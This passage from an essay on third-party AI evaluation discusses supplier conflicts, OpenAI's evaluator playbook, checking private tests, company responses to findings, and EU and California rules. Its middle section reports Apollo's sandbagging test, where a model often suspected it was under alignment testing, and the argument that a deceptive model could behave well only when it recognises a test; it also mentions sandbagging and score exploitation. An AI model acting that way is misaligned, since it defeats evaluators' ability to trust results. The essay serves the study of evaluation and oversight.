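- Both take material from the same public sources, such as one forum or one archive of exam papers.
- Both have the same language model write or label their examples.

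Data companies are the clearest case of test makers with limited independence. Scale AI, which built GSM1k and SWE-bench Pro, has also sold training data to AI developers, and in 2025 Meta bought 49% of it. Even if such a company keeps every test question secret, its training data and tests may reflect the same instructions and ideas about what makes a good answer. A model trained on its data would then have an advantage on its tests without having seen the questions.

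A private half can't reveal this advantage, so the best check is a second test from a supplier that sold nothing to any of the developers. If a supplier's customers do consistently better on its own test than on the second one, compared with models from other developers, they have probably benefited from familiarity with the supplier. (The calculation is the same as the one for home advantage between two companies that test each other's models.)

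Evaluators could publish who wrote their test items and which sources and models the writers used. If they can't name a contractor publicly, they and the developer could each give a list of suppliers to a third party, who would report only whether the lists overlap.

### What OpenAI asks of evaluators

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is one of the more detailed sets of recommendations. It asks evaluators to start by stating what claim a test is meant to support, because the right set-up depends on it:

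- To show what a model can do at its best, the evaluator should use the strongest tools and software that a capable user would have.
- To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all of them.
- To test safeguards, the evaluator should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could make with a stated budget.

A report should also explain how the evaluator checked for problems that make a score misleading. The playbook names five: exploiting the scoring, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging. For contamination, it recommends private or newly made tasks where possible.

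Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 shows why it helps evaluators to see more than a model's answers. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered nearly everything correctly, but in 52% of these cases its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control cases. Apollo knew this only because OpenAI had shared the reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognises a test, and that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internals.

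These recommendations are sensible, but they come from a company whose models the evaluators will be testing. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) see a general tension when the companies that make and sell AI are also key designers and promoters of its evaluations, which serve as marketing as well as governance. The playbook's reporting list covers the model, the tools, the budget and the content of the tasks, but not who wrote the tasks or whether those writers also supplied the developer.

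### Objections to outside test data

The most practical objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Outsiders could confirm the faults in SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. A private test with as many broken tasks might keep producing precise-looking scores for years. In the double-blind pilot, Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses, so it couldn't contest a grade.

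An evaluator can make a private test easier to check without publishing all of it. It could let a second outside group review a random sample of 200 items. If the group finds that 30% are broken, the figure for the whole test is probably within about 6 points of that. The evaluator could also publish old items as it replaces them, and show the developer a random sample of the items its model got wrong. These options reveal some items, so the evaluator needs spares.

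Outside tests are also usually small, because good items are expensive. GSM1k cost about $150 per problem. A small test can still often detect a large gap. In the invented example at the start, a test of about 100 outside requests, instead of 2,000, would detect the nine-point gap about 80% of the time. Rare failures require larger tests. An evaluator needs about 3,000 requests without a single failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one in 1,000.

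Developers also complain that outsiders often fail to get a model's best performance. This is often true, and it matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where an underestimate is falsely reassuring. OpenAI therefore advises evaluators on how to get the best performance and asks them to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its coding agent. That probably makes the results more accurate, but it also gives the developer some influence over how the outsider runs the test. An evaluator can address this by running the test with both the developer's set-up and its own, and reporting both scores.

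The best argument for using a developer's own data is that the developer knows how people use its model. An outsider may write prompts that no real user would send. MLCommons says that AILuminate's prompts are not real user prompts, and that its results vary considerably because it can use only a few of the infinitely many possible prompts. The grading, which normally uses automatic evaluators, adds more noise.

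A developer knows its own traffic, but it doesn't have to choose the test items. An embedded evaluator could draw a random sample from that traffic, remove personal details, and have its own annotators label it. The test set would then be close to what the model receives in use, and the evaluator wouldn't rely on the developer's search terms or labelling guide. It would still miss attacks that nobody has tried yet, so the evaluator should also have outsiders write some.

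### What happens to the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether companies act on what outsiders find. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate for 154 of the 179 (86%).

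The study counted a company's response only if the company explicitly attributed it to the finding, so the 86% of findings without a counted response may include problems that companies fixed quietly or without saying who reported them. Still, outsiders can't verify unannounced fixes. The researchers found some government policy response to 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of these involved binding action.

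Retesting a fix with the prompts that exposed the problem can be misleading. Suppose an evaluator finds 200 prompts that get past a model's safeguards and gives them all to the developer, who adds them to the training data. The new model will probably refuse all 200, whether or not it has become any safer. The evaluator should instead share a random 100 and withhold the rest. If the new model fails on 5% of the shared prompts and 60% of the withheld ones, the developer has mostly patched the specific prompts it received. A new set from different writers would then show how far the improvement extends beyond this evaluator's style of attack.

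### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It doesn't say that an outsider must do this. (In another passage, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* quotes, the Act refers to "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". The same study found that only 16% of the benchmark papers it reviewed used statistical methods to compare models.)

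The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Most leading Western developers have signed it, though Meta declined. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Signatories also agree not to train on the inputs or outputs of certain outside tests without the evaluator's permission.

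The code therefore covers part of the logging problem and who runs some tests, but it doesn't require evaluators to gather their own data. Its examples of good method even include train-test splits as a way to keep test data out of training.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, for each new model, how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI presents its new embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, though Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing the company to do them.

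Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US public law already provides the authority for more rigorous evaluation through its rules on measuring performance, evidence-based policymaking and government purchasing. Purchasing may be the easiest place to start, because an agency that buys a safety filter could require in the contract that the supplier report its score on data that neither the supplier nor its contractors collected. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires such a score, so a developer can satisfy both with an outside evaluator who runs a test built from the developer's own data.
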